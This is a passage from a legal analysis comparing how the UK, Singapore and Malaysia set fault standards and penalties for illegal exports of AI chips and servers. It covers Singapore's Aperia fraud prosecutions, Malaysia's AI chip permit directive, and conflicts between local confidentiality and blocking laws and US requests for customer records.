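In the United Kingdom, the Customs and Excise Management Act 1979 contains two offenses for exporting goods without a required license. The first requires no proof of fault, and the maximum fine is normally three times the value of the goods. The second applies to anyone "knowingly concerned" in the export who intends to evade the license requirement, and it carries up to ten years in prison for goods under strategic export controls. A company that illegally exports £10 million of servers because of a clerk's honest mistake could face a criminal fine of up to £30 million, whereas the same mistake would be a civil matter in the United States.

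Both offenses depend on whether the sale needed a license. Britain's catch-all for unlisted goods comes closer to a duty of inquiry than the EU's. An exporter with grounds for suspecting that its goods may be for weapons of mass destruction needs a license unless it has made "all reasonable enquiries" and is satisfied that they won't be. Britain's control on military uses, which was extended to China in 2022, applies only if the exporter is aware of the use or the government has informed it.

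Britain can also impose civil penalties on companies that breach sanctions without knowing or having reason to suspect it. The Treasury's sanctions office has had this power over financial sanctions since June 2022. The Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation gained similar powers in October 2024 over some trade, such as a British company's sales of sanctioned goods between two foreign countries. The tax and customs authority, HMRC, handles exports from Britain itself.

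Parliament set the maximum civil penalty at £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater, so a £10 million sale could bring a penalty of up to £5 million. In a criminal case over goods that reached Russia indirectly, by contrast, the seller generally has a defense if it had no reasonable cause to suspect they were going there. Like the EU directive, these powers cover sanctions breaches, so they apply to a sale to China only if it breaches British sanctions.

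### Singapore's server case

Singapore is prosecuting the buyers in a large AI server case for fraud instead of export violations. Prosecutors accuse Alan Wei Zhaolun, the chief executive of the Aperia Group, and two colleagues of deceiving Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, they allegedly told the suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Another defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out.

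The servers went to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that it was unclear whether Malaysia was their final destination, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*.

Prosecutors probably had several reasons for charging fraud. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) reports that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but does act against fraud. Prosecutors also don't need to show where the servers ended up, only that the buyers lied about who would use them. Police say the fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, according to IBTimes Singapore's *Singapore Charges 3, Including Chinese National After Probe into Nvidia Server Fraud*. A first offense under Singapore's strategic goods law normally carries up to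 two years.

A fraud charge treats the supplier as the victim, so the court does not decide whether Dell or Super Micro should have checked more carefully. But if the supplier never asks who the end user is, the buyer may never have to make the false statement that prosecutors need. The end-user certificates that BIS recommends can therefore help prosecutors convict a dishonest buyer even in a country that does not enforce American export controls.

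In November 2026, prosecutors brought charges that come closer to a negligence standard. They accuse Superphi, NJ Global Financial and Shi, an executive of both companies, of acquiring the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the companies bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, for more than US$100 million. Police allege that they had "reasonable grounds to believe" the servers came from a crime.

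Under that test, a court can ask what the buyers should have concluded from the facts they had, but those facts have to point to the fraud on the suppliers. If Superphi had good reason to think the servers were going to China but no reason to think Aperia had lied to get them, this charge would fail.

For each charge, Shi faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000. The companies face up to S$1 million per charge or twice the criminal proceeds, whichever is greater. If a court counted the full price of the servers, about S$129 million, as proceeds, the maximum for the two companies together would be about S$258 million.

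Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies in the case. The charges remain unproven, and Wei's lawyer has rejected those against his client. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027.

### Malaysia's permit for American AI chips

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) introduced a control on AI chips on July 14, 2025. The control uses the American thresholds for TPP and performance density, so it covers largely the same chips as ECCN 3A090. The WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) lists the measure as active in July 2026.

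Two documents from Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) differ on when an exporter has to act. *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced that "all" such shipments need a permit. The legal text, *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), is narrower and requires an exporter to notify the ministry 30 days in advance if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a "restricted activity". Malaysian law defines this as support for weapons of mass destruction or dealings with people engaged in such support.

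An exporter accused of sending servers to a games company in Shenzhen without a permit could therefore argue that it never had to notify anyone. The ministry could reply that, under a later paragraph of the directive, "any person" who intends to export the chips must apply for a permit once officials have decided whether the shipment may proceed. The exporter has the better argument, because the directive relies on a section of the Strategic Trade Act that covers only restricted activities.

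Exporters would be unwise to rely on the narrow trigger. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* asks everyone whose chips meet the thresholds, or who can't tell whether they do, to submit an assessment form. It also advises "Know Your Customer" checks and lists red flags, such as shell companies and data centers that order unusually large numbers of chips for no clear purpose. The permit application must include the American reexport license, so Malaysia's decision depends partly on BIS's. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* adds that chips already on Malaysia's main control list need a permit regardless of the directive.

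The guideline gives two levels of penalty. An intentional or knowing breach carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both for a person, and a fine of up to RM20 million for a company. The maximums are half as high for a breach that is "unintentional or without knowledge".

An exporter can unknowingly breach a duty that depends on knowledge or suspicion. It may have had reasonable grounds to suspect a weapons program without actually suspecting one, which is close to negligence. Or it may have known the facts but not the law. The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) applies its lower level of penalty for exporting listed goods to people who did not know that exporting without a permit was unlawful.

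Those penalties were originally minimums. Under the 2010 bill, a company that exported listed goods without a permit and without knowing that this was illegal faced a fine of at least RM10 million. To make the law friendlier to trade, Malaysia's *Strategic Trade (Amendment) Act 2017* made that figure a maximum, so a judge can now give a careless exporter a small fine.

Malaysia requires permits for AI chips that leave or pass through the country, but not for chips that stay and serve Chinese customers remotely. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, importing AI chips requires no license, and data centers do not have to reveal their end users. Industry sources estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia sets stricter terms than Malaysian law, requiring its cloud partners to provide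 some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

### The standards compared

| Law | Who owes the duty, and what triggers it | Fault required | Maximum penalty | Known use against AI chip sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU export regulation, catch-all | Exporters of unlisted goods for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Awareness; in some countries, grounds for suspicion | Set by each member state | None known |
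| EU sanctions directive | Anyone who trades in listed dual-use goods in breach of sanctions | Intent or serious negligence | At least five years' prison; for companies, at least 5% of turnover or €40 million (possibly lower for negligence) | None known |
| UK customs act | Exporters that ship without a required license | None for the basic offense; knowledge and intent to evade for the serious one | Three times the goods' value; ten years' prison for the serious offense | Hard to tell, because HMRC has usually published settlements without names |
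| UK civil sanctions penalties | Companies that breach financial sanctions and some trade sanctions | None | £1 million or half the value of the breach | Does not cover chip sales to China as such |
| Singapore, fraud | Buyers that give suppliers false information | Dishonesty | 20 years' prison | Charges since February 2025, against buyers that allegedly resold servers |
| Singapore, proceeds of crime | Anyone who acquires goods obtained by crime | Knowledge or reasonable grounds to believe | Ten years' prison and S$500,000; companies S$1 million or twice the proceeds | Charges in November 2026, against companies that bought servers |
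| Malaysia, AI chip directive | Anyone who sends the chips out of or through Malaysia, with knowledge or suspicion of a weapons use (the ministry says always) | A lower maximum penalty for breaches without knowledge | Ten years' prison and RM10 million; companies RM20 million | Officials are reviewing reexports; no charges reported |

### What have the lower fault standards achieved?

The EU's serious-negligence offense has had little time to produce results. It can't apply to sales made before a country adopted it, and complex export cases often take years. The first official assessment, due by May 20, 2027, will cover whether member states have adopted the necessary laws. An evaluation of how well those laws work is not due until 2030.

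Even then, the figures may not show what effect the negligence standard has had. The directive requires member states to report how many people and companies they prosecute and convict, but not how many of those cases rested on negligence, so a rise in convictions could come entirely from deliberate smuggling. The offense may also lead companies to check more carefully without any prosecutions, and that effect would not appear in the statistics.

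Malaysia has had penalties for unknowing breaches for much longer, but it lacks basic information about the chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on December 1, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. If officials don't know about a shipment, they can't judge whether the exporter should have been suspicious of it.

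Singapore's prosecutors have got further using laws unrelated to export controls. They could compare the buyers' written statements with what happened to the servers. A lower fault standard would help most when investigators have the documents but can't show that anyone drew the obvious conclusion from them.

### When local law restricts the answers

Under the Remote Access Rule, a chip seller needs information about a data center's customers that a foreign operator may not be free to share. In Malaysia, most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. He adds that operators that rent out only the building and its power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

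A confidentiality agreement is easier to deal with than a law, because the client can waive it. If the client refuses, the operator must choose between breaking its contract and perhaps losing its supply of chips. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose how many American-controlled chips they import, and its trade ministry is collecting information about their customers. But an operator that tells the Malaysian government who rents the chips is not automatically entitled to tell an American seller. Malaysia expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027, probably too late for operators that need an American license by February 17.

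The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about people, not companies. It usually allows an operator in Sweden to reveal that a Shenzhen company rents 800 chips, but the names and passport details of the company's owners are personal data. Under Article 48, a foreign agency's order does not by itself justify sending such data abroad unless an international agreement supports it, although the operator may have another legal ground. An anonymous customer table would avoid much of this difficulty if BIS accepted it.

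Blocking laws, which forbid companies to cooperate with certain foreign demands, are a bigger obstacle. The EU's blocking regulation covers a list of American laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran, that doesn't include the chip controls. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid a company to give documents to a foreign authority, but they have to issue an order first.

France's law is broader. It bans disclosing commercial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign court or administrative proceedings, except through treaty channels, and a breach can mean six months in prison. Answering a seller's routine question before a sale probably falls outside the ban, because nobody is yet gathering evidence for a case. If BIS is investigating an illegal shipment and demands the operator's rental records, the ban probably applies.

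American courts don't treat such laws as a complete excuse. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the French law did not prevent an American court from ordering French companies to produce evidence, though judges should weigh the foreign country's interests. A French operator with an American subsidiary could therefore face penalties in France for answering an American request, or in the United States for refusing it.

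BIS often doesn't need a court order, because it can refuse a license, put the operator on the Entity List, or presume the seller's knowledge if the operator can't answer. So even if a local law protects the operator's customer records, the operator could still lose access to American chips.

Cooperation between governments can avoid some of these conflicts. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that his government tracks how advanced chips are used in the country's data centers and can help American officials carry out checks there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia is more cautious about acting on American accusations. It will review suspicious reexports itself, under Malaysian law, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. But it has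 promised to tell data centers not to serve the companies that the United States blacklisted in November, The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports.

Both countries also want more information from the United States. Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance" from American officials in its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's chips. Malaysian customs officers could compare such a list with export records to find chips that left the country without a permit. The operators' customer records would stay confidential.
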